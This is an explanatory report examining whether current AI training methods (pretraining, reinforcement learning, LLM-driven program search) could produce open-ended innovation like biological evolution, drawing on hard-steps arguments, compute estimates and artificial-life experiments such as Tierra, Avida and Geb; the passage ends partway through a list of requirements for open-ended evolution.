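# Whether current AI training is enough for open-ended, self-accelerating innovation

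## What the question asks, and how evolution and AI training work

Open-ended innovation is the continued production of new things that work, without the novelty ever levelling off. Biological evolution, which nobody planned, is the standard example. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, put the origin of life at about 3.5 billion years ago, cells with a nucleus at 2 billion, multicellular organisms at 1 billion and the genus *Homo* at 3 million, with complexity rising exponentially. Companies that train AI also search an enormous space of possibilities under a measure of success, and some people infer that AI training could become just as inventive, and therefore dangerous.

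Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Search under selection produced biological innovation. (Search means any process that tries candidates from a space of possibilities and moves towards those that score better.) The next two sections test this against the history of life and against attempts to run evolution on computers.
2. AI training is search under selection. The comparison of the two mechanisms below tests this.
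3. So AI training can produce comparable innovation. Most of the disagreement lies here, and the sections on variation, selection, accumulation and growth take it up.
4. Such innovation would be dangerous. A later section gives the reasons for and against.

In *AI is found, not designed*, Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training who campaigns for a pause in AI development, comes close to making the whole argument. She writes that engineers search for AI minds among the possible settings of trillions of parameters rather than designing them. She calls natural selection "basically the same process" as this method, and concludes that nobody knows what the minds found this way can do. That is a reason to worry about any single model, but it does not show that the search would keep innovating. A program that tunes a thermostat's settings also tries to raise a score, and nobody expects open-ended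 innovation from it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further in *Evolvable AI*, arguing that AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish a breeder setting, in which humans choose what reproduces, from an ecosystem setting, in which survival in an open environment determines what does. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they overstate how close such systems are. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) notes that he agrees uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a serious threat, so they disagree much more about the third premise than the fourth.

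### How natural selection works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains the process with one of Darwin's examples. Some wolves happen to have longer legs, so they run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, which inherit the long legs. After many generations, long legs are common. The selection pressure comes from limits on population growth. Any population, even one of slow-breeding elephants, would keep multiplying if hunger, predators, disease and weather did not stop some members from reproducing.

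In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring take after their parents in this respect. None of this requires foresight. Small improvements add up over many rounds of selection, which is how a light-sensitive patch can become an eye.

The conditions do not guarantee novelty, however, or even change. Take a gene that comes in two versions, A and a, with frequencies p and q. Let w_D, w_H and w_R be the fitness (roughly, the rate of reproduction) of organisms with two copies of A, one copy and none. The frequency of A in the next generation is then

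p′ = (w_D p² + w_H pq) / (w_D p² + 2w_H pq + w_R q²)

If w_D > w_H > w_R, version A takes over, and selection can't change the population further until a mutation supplies another version. If organisms with one copy of each version do best, both versions settle at a steady frequency and the population stops changing, even though variation, inheritance and selection are all still present. A process can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions and still stop changing, so finding them in AI training is not enough to show that it is open-ended.

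### How a current model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a convenient example, a family of six models. A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made them and released the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights.

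Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The weights start out random. The model predicts each next token in a passage, and a formula turns its errors into a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the true token a low probability. Calculus then yields the gradient, which states for every weight at once how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

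θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and α for the step size. The program repeats this update, called gradient descent, for each batch. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and then trained on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen text. Fitness at this stage is how well the model predicts text that people or other models have already written.

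In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an evaluator scores the results. "Evaluator" here means anything that assigns fitness to an output. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the tasks are chess puzzles, and the reward is 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and gives each an advantage, A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, and the advantage is about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. A gradient step then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

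If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The method can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. The opposite problem, called entropy collapse, occurs when the attempts become too similar. Late reinforcement learning on mathematics caused this in the K2-Horizon team's smallest model, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding. For the largest model, the team trained a separate copy in each of five areas, such as search and tool use, and merged the copies into one. It then looked for the remaining gaps and trained the model on demonstrations that targeted them, with people making the choices between stages.

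The third method looks most like evolution. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern, which goes back to the systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. A population of computer programs takes the place of the organisms. The search software shows a language model one or more parent programs with their scores, the model writes a changed version, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores it. An archive keeps the best program of each kind, for instance the best at each level of complexity, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else. Several populations, known as islands, run side by side and occasionally exchange their best programs.

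One of the tasks Peng and colleagues set was bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. The search started from a textbook rule (use the fullest bin that still has room) and had three islands, or separate populations of programs, with 30 submissions each. In their version, the language model can write and run its own experiments before it submits a program. With three language models, this produced better programs than the same system without experiments. This differs from biological evolution, where mutations are not tested before selection acts on them.

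The archive improves during such a search, but the model that proposes the changes stays the same. In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), which applies the method to particle physics, the weights, the evaluator and the objective are all fixed within a run, and the coding agent cannot edit the evaluator.

### Where gradient descent resembles selection and where it differs

The resemblance between evolution and gradient descent is exact in one limiting case. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, considered a single network, with no population, that learns by mutation alone. Each mutation adds a small random number, with variance σ², to every weight, and is kept with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), where ΔU is the resulting change in loss. Improvements therefore always survive, and harmful changes survive less often the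 worse they are. As the mutations become very small, the average path of the weights becomes that of gradient descent with step size βσ²/2.

Frank, in a 2025 article in the journal *Entropy*, widens the result by writing natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods as special cases of one law, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, in which a force f pushes towards better performance, M rescales the push, b adds momentum and ξ is noise. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that this classifies methods without showing which of them a population could carry out. Grimmer's own derivation starts from an asexual population and recovers gradient descent when the noise takes a particular form. Adam, a very widely used optimizer, fits this derivation only after a change to its momentum term.

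So the second premise holds for the local mechanism of taking small steps uphill on a score, but the mathematics covers only that mechanism. Whitelam and colleagues note that schemes with interacting populations, or with mutations to the structure of the network, do not reduce to simple gradient descent, and living things have counterparts of both.

One difference between evolution and AI training is the number of lineages, or lines of systems in which each inherits from an earlier one. Nature runs millions in parallel, while developers mostly run one. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a good reason for this, which is that a single big model yields more capability than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs for the same amount of computation. But it leaves developers with few alternatives if that one design can only improve so far. Erden and Faltings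 add that gradient descent works on the variation in the initial random weights and cannot renew it without damaging what the network has already learned. That seems right about weights but less clearly right about behaviour, since in reinforcement learning the model produces new attempts at every step.

AI training also has the advantage of making directed changes. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, while a gradient gives the best small change to billions of weights in one calculation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, points out that evolvable AI could also pass on traits acquired in use and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

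The two kinds of step can reach similar scores but leave a model at quite different starting points for later training. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared them on the same 4-billion-weight language model. The evolutionary method made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scored them and moved the weights towards the alterations that did well. Given enough rounds, it slightly beat GRPO on each of four tasks, for example 74.0% against 68.8% in mathematics. But when the model learned the four tasks one after another, the evolutionary method moved the weights roughly 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did, mostly in directions irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%.

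Evolution and AI training also differ in their objectives. A wolf's fitness depends on the deer, and deer evolve too, so success changes the problem. In pretraining the target is a fixed body of text, and in most reinforcement learning the tasks and the evaluator are also fixed, so these searches can finish. Whether anything in AI training changes the target as the model succeeds is probably more important for the third premise than any of the equivalence proofs.

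### Divergence and growth

"The same kind of innovation" covers two properties, and a process can have one without the other. Divergence is the continued production of working novelties that are less and less like the starting point. Growth is an increase in capability or resources that feeds back into the rate of further increase. This pair of terms is the report's own shorthand. Researchers more often speak of open-endedness, which has several formal measures.

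A computer worm multiplies without diverging. Each infected machine infects others, so the number of copies can grow exponentially, but every copy is the same program.

A contained digital ecology might diverge, meaning that it keeps producing new kinds of things, without growing. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a grid of cells that live, die and pass on their genes with no objective. In many runs, the population stayed roughly level for 1,000 generations while many genetic lines survived. In a contrasting run, the grid filled up, few cells died, and the system settled into fixed colonies. This is a plateau, a state in which the search continues but produces nothing new in kind. Even the runs in which many genetic lines survived show only that diversity can last without growth. They don't show divergence, because old variety may persist while nothing new appears.

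Human culture produces open-ended, self-accelerating innovation. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons, and some inventions, such as writing and printing, made later ones come faster.

### What "enough" means

A person who asks whether present training is enough may have any of three questions in mind:

- Are the ingredients sufficient as they stand? Then today's methods at today's scale already produce divergence and growth.
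- Are they sufficient with more computation? Then the same methods, scaled up but otherwise unchanged, would get there with no further human idea.
- Are they sufficient to let AI find what is missing? Then the methods would stall by themselves, but AI systems built with them could discover the missing ingredient.

The three questions may well have different answers. Scaling alone could end in a plateau but, before then, yield a system good enough at research to invent a better method. Biology offers a loose precedent, since the evolution of genes produced brains, and brains started a second, much faster process of their own. Evidence of a present limitation therefore bears directly on the question about today's systems. It bears on the question about scale only if more computation would not remove the limitation, and hardly at all on the question about AI research unless the limitation is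 in research ability.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides progress in both evolution and science into generating variants, selecting those that work better, and building new variants on earlier successes in an open-ended way. The methods described above differ greatly in how they handle these three parts.

| Process | Generation | Selection | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Mutation and recombination of genes | Survival and reproduction | Genes, across generations |
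| Pretraining | Random initial weights; after that, computed changes | Loss on existing text | Weights, until the run ends |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | An evaluator's reward | Weights, until the run ends |
| Program search | Edits by a language model | An evaluator's score | An archive of programs; the model stays the same |
| Human culture | People's ideas | Experiment, use and argument | Books, tools and teaching |

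The table has no column for growth because a process could generate, select and accumulate forever at the same slow pace. Whether each gain speeds up the next is a separate question.

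## What the success of biological evolution proves about AI training

Everyone in this debate accepts that evolution produced human intelligence, but they disagree about how much that shows about other search processes. Most discuss intelligence rather than innovation in general, which is reasonable because intelligence allowed human culture to keep innovating.

### The existence proof

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and Moravec thought intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more formal in 2010. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

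*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. The argument from problem difficulty is that a blind process produced intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will solve it in their own way. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that people will get comparable results by running artificial evolution on fast enough computers. Current AI training falls somewhere between the two, because gradient descent is not evolution, yet engineers use it to find abilities they could not have designed by hand.

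The argument from problem difficulty depends on how good engineers are, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone confident enough in engineers doesn't need evolution as evidence. Both versions also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Suppose that one run of evolution on one planet takes C units of computation and produces intelligence with probability p. Repeating independent runs until one succeeds takes 1/p runs on average, which is two if p is one half and a million if p is one in a million. The expected amount of computation is therefore C/p. Shulman and Bostrom also consider a p of 1 in 10^1000, which would require more computation than any conceivable computer could perform.

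Evolution's success on Earth doesn't show that p, the probability that evolution produces intelligence on a planet with life, is high. Finding intelligence on a randomly chosen planet with life would be strong evidence of a high p, because that result is a million times more probable if p is 1 than if p is one in a million. But people did not pick Earth at random. Every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors, whether this happens on most planets with life or on hardly any, so the observation can't distinguish between these cases. It is evidence only against values of p so small that intelligence would probably have arisen nowhere in the universe.

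Philosophers disagree about whether this objection is sound. It relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of their kind. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, which is that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom show the difference between self-sampling and self-indication with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Heads is 100 times as likely as tails under self-sampling alone, since everyone would be in such a room after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. Self-indication cancels this advantage by giving tails 100 times as much weight, because tails creates 100 times as many people.

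Applied to evolution, self-indication makes easy intelligence about 10^1000 times as likely as the 1-in-10^1000 case, so the existence proof holds almost regardless of the biological evidence. But self-indication also requires anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. People who find that unacceptable still have to use the history of life to answer the question about p.

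### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find clever animals on distant branches of the tree of life, so such animals are evidence about p.

Intelligence evolved several times on Earth. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are similarly capable. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, on a third line, also use tools. Evolution therefore seems able to get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal without unusual luck.

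Shulman and Bostrom caution that a crow's brain may work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program cannot be extended to other tasks. All these animals also inherited neurons, which they say evolved only once, and perhaps some obscure trait that made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins and regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had.

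No other living species has advanced from a crow's level of ability to a human's. That step may be hard, or the first species to complete it may prevent others from doing so. The extinction of every other human species is consistent with the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Hard steps

The timing of human evolution provides further evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so intelligence might typically take far less time than that to evolve, or far more. If it typically took far less, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. Carter concluded that it typically takes far more, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it happened in time. In his model, the delay comes from a few "hard steps",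 each of which would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable.

If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Some planets will complete them before habitability ends at time T, and the fraction of these that finish by time t is

F(t) = (t/T)ⁿ

Later estimates shortened Earth's habitable life to about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, so 80% of it has passed. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that completed them would have done so as early as Earth did. With hundreds of hard steps, practically none would. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and at most one in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

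The formula includes the number of steps but not their difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that people must pick by trial and error within an hour. The few who succeed open a lock in about 20 minutes or less, whether it takes 100 hours or a million years on average. Timing can therefore limit the number of hard steps without setting any minimum for p. Three steps with a chance of one in a billion each would make p equal to 10^-27, and the fossil record would look the same.

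*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the expected waiting times for the major evolutionary transitions are probably longer than Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The estimate starts from deliberately uninformative assumptions about how long each transition takes. Those assumptions probably account for much of the result, because the dates of the transitions cannot rule out that they were extremely difficult.

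Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the end of the Hadean bombardment, but this early start does not support the optimists' case either. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains that if the later steps in evolution are slow, observers will only ever arise on planets where life started early.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps at all. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason to think these improbable is that each apparently happened only once. Mills and colleagues give three other explanations for that:

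- Other lineages made the same step and died out without a trace. By one estimate, life could have begun at least ten times and left a single surviving line.
- The first lineage to make the step took the available resources and kept later ones from getting started.
- The first lineage destroyed the conditions that made the step possible. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, for example, and life could not begin again in such an atmosphere.

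An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily the evidence that an evolutionary step happened twice could disappear. Biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired photosynthetic organelles directly from free-living bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* acquired its own in the same way some 90 to 140 million years ago, and only three of its photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

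Mills and colleagues also propose an explanation for the late arrival of humans. Earth's surface may have become suitable for complex life only after geological and biological changes, such as the build-up of oxygen. Humans would then have appeared soon after their evolution became possible. The team presents this as a testable alternative and does not claim to have refuted Carter.

In the most recent paper in the dispute, *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) place the difficulty elsewhere. They conjecture that life had two great obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each required a code and its interpreter to develop together. Genes specify the molecules that read genes, so neither is of much use without the other, and a partly developed system easily breaks down. If this is right, AI developers have avoided both obstacles, because computers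 already execute coded instructions and language models train on text written by people.

The same applies to most of the other candidates, since training a neural network does not require evolving photosynthesis again. An AI search needs luck only for what people cannot supply, and evolution apparently needed little luck to get from simple nervous systems to clever animals. The relevant probability for AI could therefore be high even if p for a whole planet is tiny. The remaining uncertainty is about the design of neurons and the step from clever animals to people.

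### How much computation evolution used

Luck aside, even one run of evolution would take a lot of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much it would take to simulate every nervous system that ever lived. They assumed 10^19 insects alive at a time, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to account for all other animals, giving 10^25 neurons. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take a computer that performs between 10^31 and 10^44 arithmetic operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

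The better-known figure is from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing training runs with several biological quantities. One of these, the evolution anchor, is the computation "performed over evolution since the first neurons", in the words of Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*. Cotra multiplied about 10^16 seconds by 10^25 operations per second to get 10^41 operations, and regarded this as an upper bound on what AI would need.

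Others have adjusted the figure in both directions. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposes a slightly lower bound, 1.79 × 10^40. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that the calculation covers only brains. A simulation would also have to include the environment animals evolved in, such as weather, predators and food, which could raise the computation required by many orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this point and thought a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a faithful copy of nature, though nobody knows how simple it could be.

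Current training runs are far below these numbers. Epoch AI put the largest run it knew of, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. In October 2026 the New York Times put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 (cited in Parekh 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). Cotra's estimate for evolution is a hundred trillion times the Astra figure. Epoch AI found that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, closing the gap would take another 20 years.

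Developers may not need to close this gap, because evolution produced intelligence wastefully. Much of its selection favored other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers can avoid such waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 5 would leave artificial evolution far out of reach, while a reduction of 25 would mean that a single run at Cotra's figure would use less compute than training many existing models did.

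Efficiency has been hard to predict even for ordinary AI training. Cotra's forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to algorithms improving efficiency by about 200% a year, when Cotra had expected about 30%.

### Whether evolution is the right comparison

These estimates all treat AI training as a counterpart of evolution. The previous section described how similar the two are as ways of increasing a score, but they may play quite different roles in producing intelligence.

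In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI system starts to gain abilities far faster than its training process was adding them. People who expect one often cite human history, in which culture overtook genetic evolution in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Pope attributes that jump to an unusual inefficiency in evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learned is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains.

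Pope supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once humans could teach their children, some of this learning passed to the next generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope argues that AI developers can't get a similar jump, because they already put most of their computation into the learning itself rather than into a slow outer search over designs. They do start each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computation than the last that reusing earlier training would not produce such a jump either.

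Pope makes a good case that the human leap was sudden because of a special cause. The argument is much less informative about whether AI can sustain innovation. Pope also does not rule out rapid progress by other routes, such as AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data.

Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model for AI training but thinks Pope has explained only part of human progress. Besides passing on knowledge, people had to judge which ideas were worth keeping and build on them. They did this for thousands of years with essentially the same brains and no outside help. AI models, by contrast, have improved largely because people gave them more data, more computation and better training methods.

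Byrnes proposed a different comparison earlier, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

| In biology | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime of learning (Byrnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The training run | Engineers who write the code, with some automatic tuning |
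| The genome | The trained weights | The training code |
| A lifetime of learning | Whatever the finished model learns in use | The training run |

Byrnes expects people, rather than an automatic search, to design an AGI's learning algorithm. Automatic search is good at finding programs that are complicated but need little computing to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on a few general principles but can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing millions of them would take a great deal of computing. Engineers similarly copied birds' wings without using an evolutionary search to design aircraft. The program search described in the previous section weakens this argument somewhat, because language models can now propose sensible changes to an algorithm and need far fewer trials than random mutation would.

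The amount of computation needed depends greatly on which comparison is used. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has just under 10^11 neurons, and that simulating each one takes between 1,000 operations per second in a very simple model and 1.2 million in an electrically realistic one. At those rates, simulating twenty years of learning would take between 6 × 10^22 and 8 × 10^25 operations, less than the largest training runs already use. Only a considerably more detailed model of the neuron would raise the total above those runs. So if Byrnes's comparison is right, developers probably have enough computation already, and any shortage must be in the learning algorithm, the data or the conditions in which the system learns. Evolution's search would then matter mainly because it discovered the human learning algorithm.

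### Whether important ideas are still missing

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a powerful mind requires many separate algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them by varying many aspects of the design at once and exploring many lines in parallel for an immense time. It also had rich feedback, because each design had to grow into a working mind through a lifetime of sensing, acting and thinking. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI researchers have not matched this, because they have few such ideas and the ones they have are not impressive.

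This is a strong reply to anyone who takes evolution's success as a guarantee for AI training. Gradient descent searches for good weights within a design that people have already chosen, and if the design lacks something essential, better weights may not supply it. But nobody has a list of the missing ideas, so their number is unknown. Benson-Tilsen infers that they exist partly from models' need for huge amounts of training data and their weak results on really new problems. This is a judgement about the models of 2025, and the section on variation examines it.

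Demski agreed that those models had such weaknesses but doubted that they were fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, for instance, researchers adjusted the design of small language models and trained them repeatedly on about as much text as a person encounters. The models reached the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, so at least some of the need for data came from choices that developers can change. However, GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and the BabyLM models still fell far short of a person who learned from the same amount of language.

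Another participant compared the search for missing ideas to whack-a-mole, because whenever developers fix one shortcoming, another appears. Demski accepted the comparison but replied that developers can try again if an attempt to make AI more capable fails, having lost only time and money. The first serious mistake with dangerous AI, by contrast, could leave no chance to try again. Developers had already changed course twice, first by training models on human feedback and then by rewarding correct reasoning. This makes it plausible that people will eventually find whatever is missing, but it doesn't show that they will do so soon. In arguing this, Demski also concedes that present methods may be insufficient.

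Demski's other reply is that people don't have to find all the remaining ideas themselves, because AI systems could keep some basic limitations and still become good enough at research to "take the wheel" and look for them. Evolution produced some things that improved its own search, such as sexual reproduction, which increases genetic diversity, but before humans none of them worked by doing research. Demski's argument depends on how well AI can do research, and the biological record provides little evidence about that.

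## What happened when evolution was run on computers

Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to recreate living processes in software, have spent more than 60 years giving computers variation, inheritance and selection to see whether innovation follows. Their work is the most direct test of whether these three ingredients are enough, because the programmer knows exactly what else the system contains. In many of the experiments, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mistakes.

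### Tierra

The best-known early system is Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) put a single program of 80 instructions into a block of memory with room for 60,000. The program measures its own length, reserves space for a copy, copies itself one instruction at a time and releases the copy as an independent program. Variation comes from random errors, mainly during copying, when one bit is flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

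Each program in Ray's system receives slices of processor time in turn. When memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs. Older ones generally go first, and errors move a program closer to deletion. Programs that copy themselves quickly and reliably therefore leave more descendants, even though Ray gave them no score to maximise.

The original program in Tierra could only copy itself, yet parasites usually appeared within a few million executed instructions. One arose from a single flipped bit, which made the marker for the copying routine look like the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions, and its offspring lacked the copying routine. They could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra stops programs from overwriting their neighbours' code but not from running it.

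An arms race followed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite, until a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could live alongside them. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and made it copy them instead. Once the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites to extinction, 61-instruction programs spread. These could reproduce only next to others of their kind. Then 27-instruction "cheaters" settled between them and intercepted control of the processor whenever one neighbour passed it to another.

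Ray planned none of this, so it counts as real innovation, but the innovation did not continue. The longest runs, in which neither small nor large programs had a built-in advantage, lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions. Programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time, and then programs of 400 to 800 instructions suddenly replaced them. Ray never saw such a population then move to much larger or smaller sizes. When the system favoured large programs, they usually stopped growing in the upper hundreds of instructions, although in one run they grew past 23,000.

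Longer programs were not more complex either. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish sorted the programs from a run of 6 billion instructions into 26 types according to how they affected one another, then estimated how much of each program mattered to its behaviour by checking which instructions could change without any effect. The estimate was about 70 instructions for Ray's 80-instruction ancestor, and no later type had a higher one. For one descendant that was 397 instructions long, the estimate was only about 34.

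### Avida

Tierra's programs had only each other to adapt to. In Avida, a similar system, programs can also earn processor time by doing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how evolution produces complexity. Each population consisted of 3,600 programs on a grid, where each new program replaced a neighbour or its parent. Copying errors changed, inserted or deleted instructions.

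The team rewarded nine logic functions. Performing the easiest doubled a program's processor time, and performing the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they match. A program had to get all 32 positions right to receive any reward for EQU.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions were also rewarded. When the team rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, none evolved it, even though they tested about three-quarters more genomes on average. Removing the reward for one or two of the simpler functions made little difference, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. EQU therefore needed some useful intermediate stages to evolve, but no particular stage was essential.

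Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. When EQU first appeared, it depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The mutation just before that had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation, so a search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded a step this lineage needed.

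Avida shows that selection can build complexity from simple parts if the environment rewards the stages along the way. But in this experiment, the researchers supplied those stages, which consisted of only nine functions. The lineage they traced eventually performed all nine, after which there were no new functions for the environment to reward. Standish reports that Avida's organisms grew more complex while they had a sequence of tasks to attempt, but still counts Avida among the systems that eventually stop producing novelty.

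### Geb

One way round this limit is to let the organisms determine what is useful. Channon and Damper, in *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, argued that selecting by a designer's criteria is not enough to produce behaviour the designer could not have built by hand. Channon's system Geb is a virtual world of simple agents that move, fight and reproduce. Genes determine the neural network that controls each agent, and the genome can grow. Which agents reproduce depends on the other agents, which are also evolving, rather than on a score.

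Geb is the most successful of the classic systems by formal standards. Channon (2006), in *Unbounded evolutionary dynamics in a system of agents*, reported that it was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the best-known statistical test of open-endedness. Channon then criticised the test and revised it, and Geb passed the revised version too. According to Channon, it was the only system to have done so as of 2019.

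Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) write in *Open-endedness* that creatures in computer worlds where evolution was simulated learned to chase each other or grow faster, but that little else of interest happened and all of these worlds fell far short of nature.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) tested whether Geb's agents would keep getting more complex in a larger system. Channon enlarged the world and the maximum number of neurons per agent, in runs that took years and included billions of births. Enlarging only one of these raised the complexity of the most complex agent up to a ceiling. Enlarging both together kept raising it, but only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase added the same amount of complexity.

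### Taylor's five requirements

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, concluded from six decades of research on evolution in computers that variation, differential reproduction and inheritance are not enough for open-ended evolution. Most systems fairly soon stop producing anything qualitatively new. Taylor proposed five requirements instead, each of which some systems have failed to meet.

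1. *Individuals must reproduce robustly.* The mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern on a grid of cells that could build copies of itself. It couldn't repair itself, however, so interference from a neighbour could destroy it. Tierra and Avida avoid this by protecting each program's memory, which also limits how programs can affect one another.

2. *The medium must allow practically unlimited diversity, both of individuals and of interactions.* Avida's programs take in numbers and put out numbers. They can evolve new calculations, but not the equivalent of an eye or a wing, and Taylor points out that new ways of sensing and acting were among evolution's most remarkable inventions.

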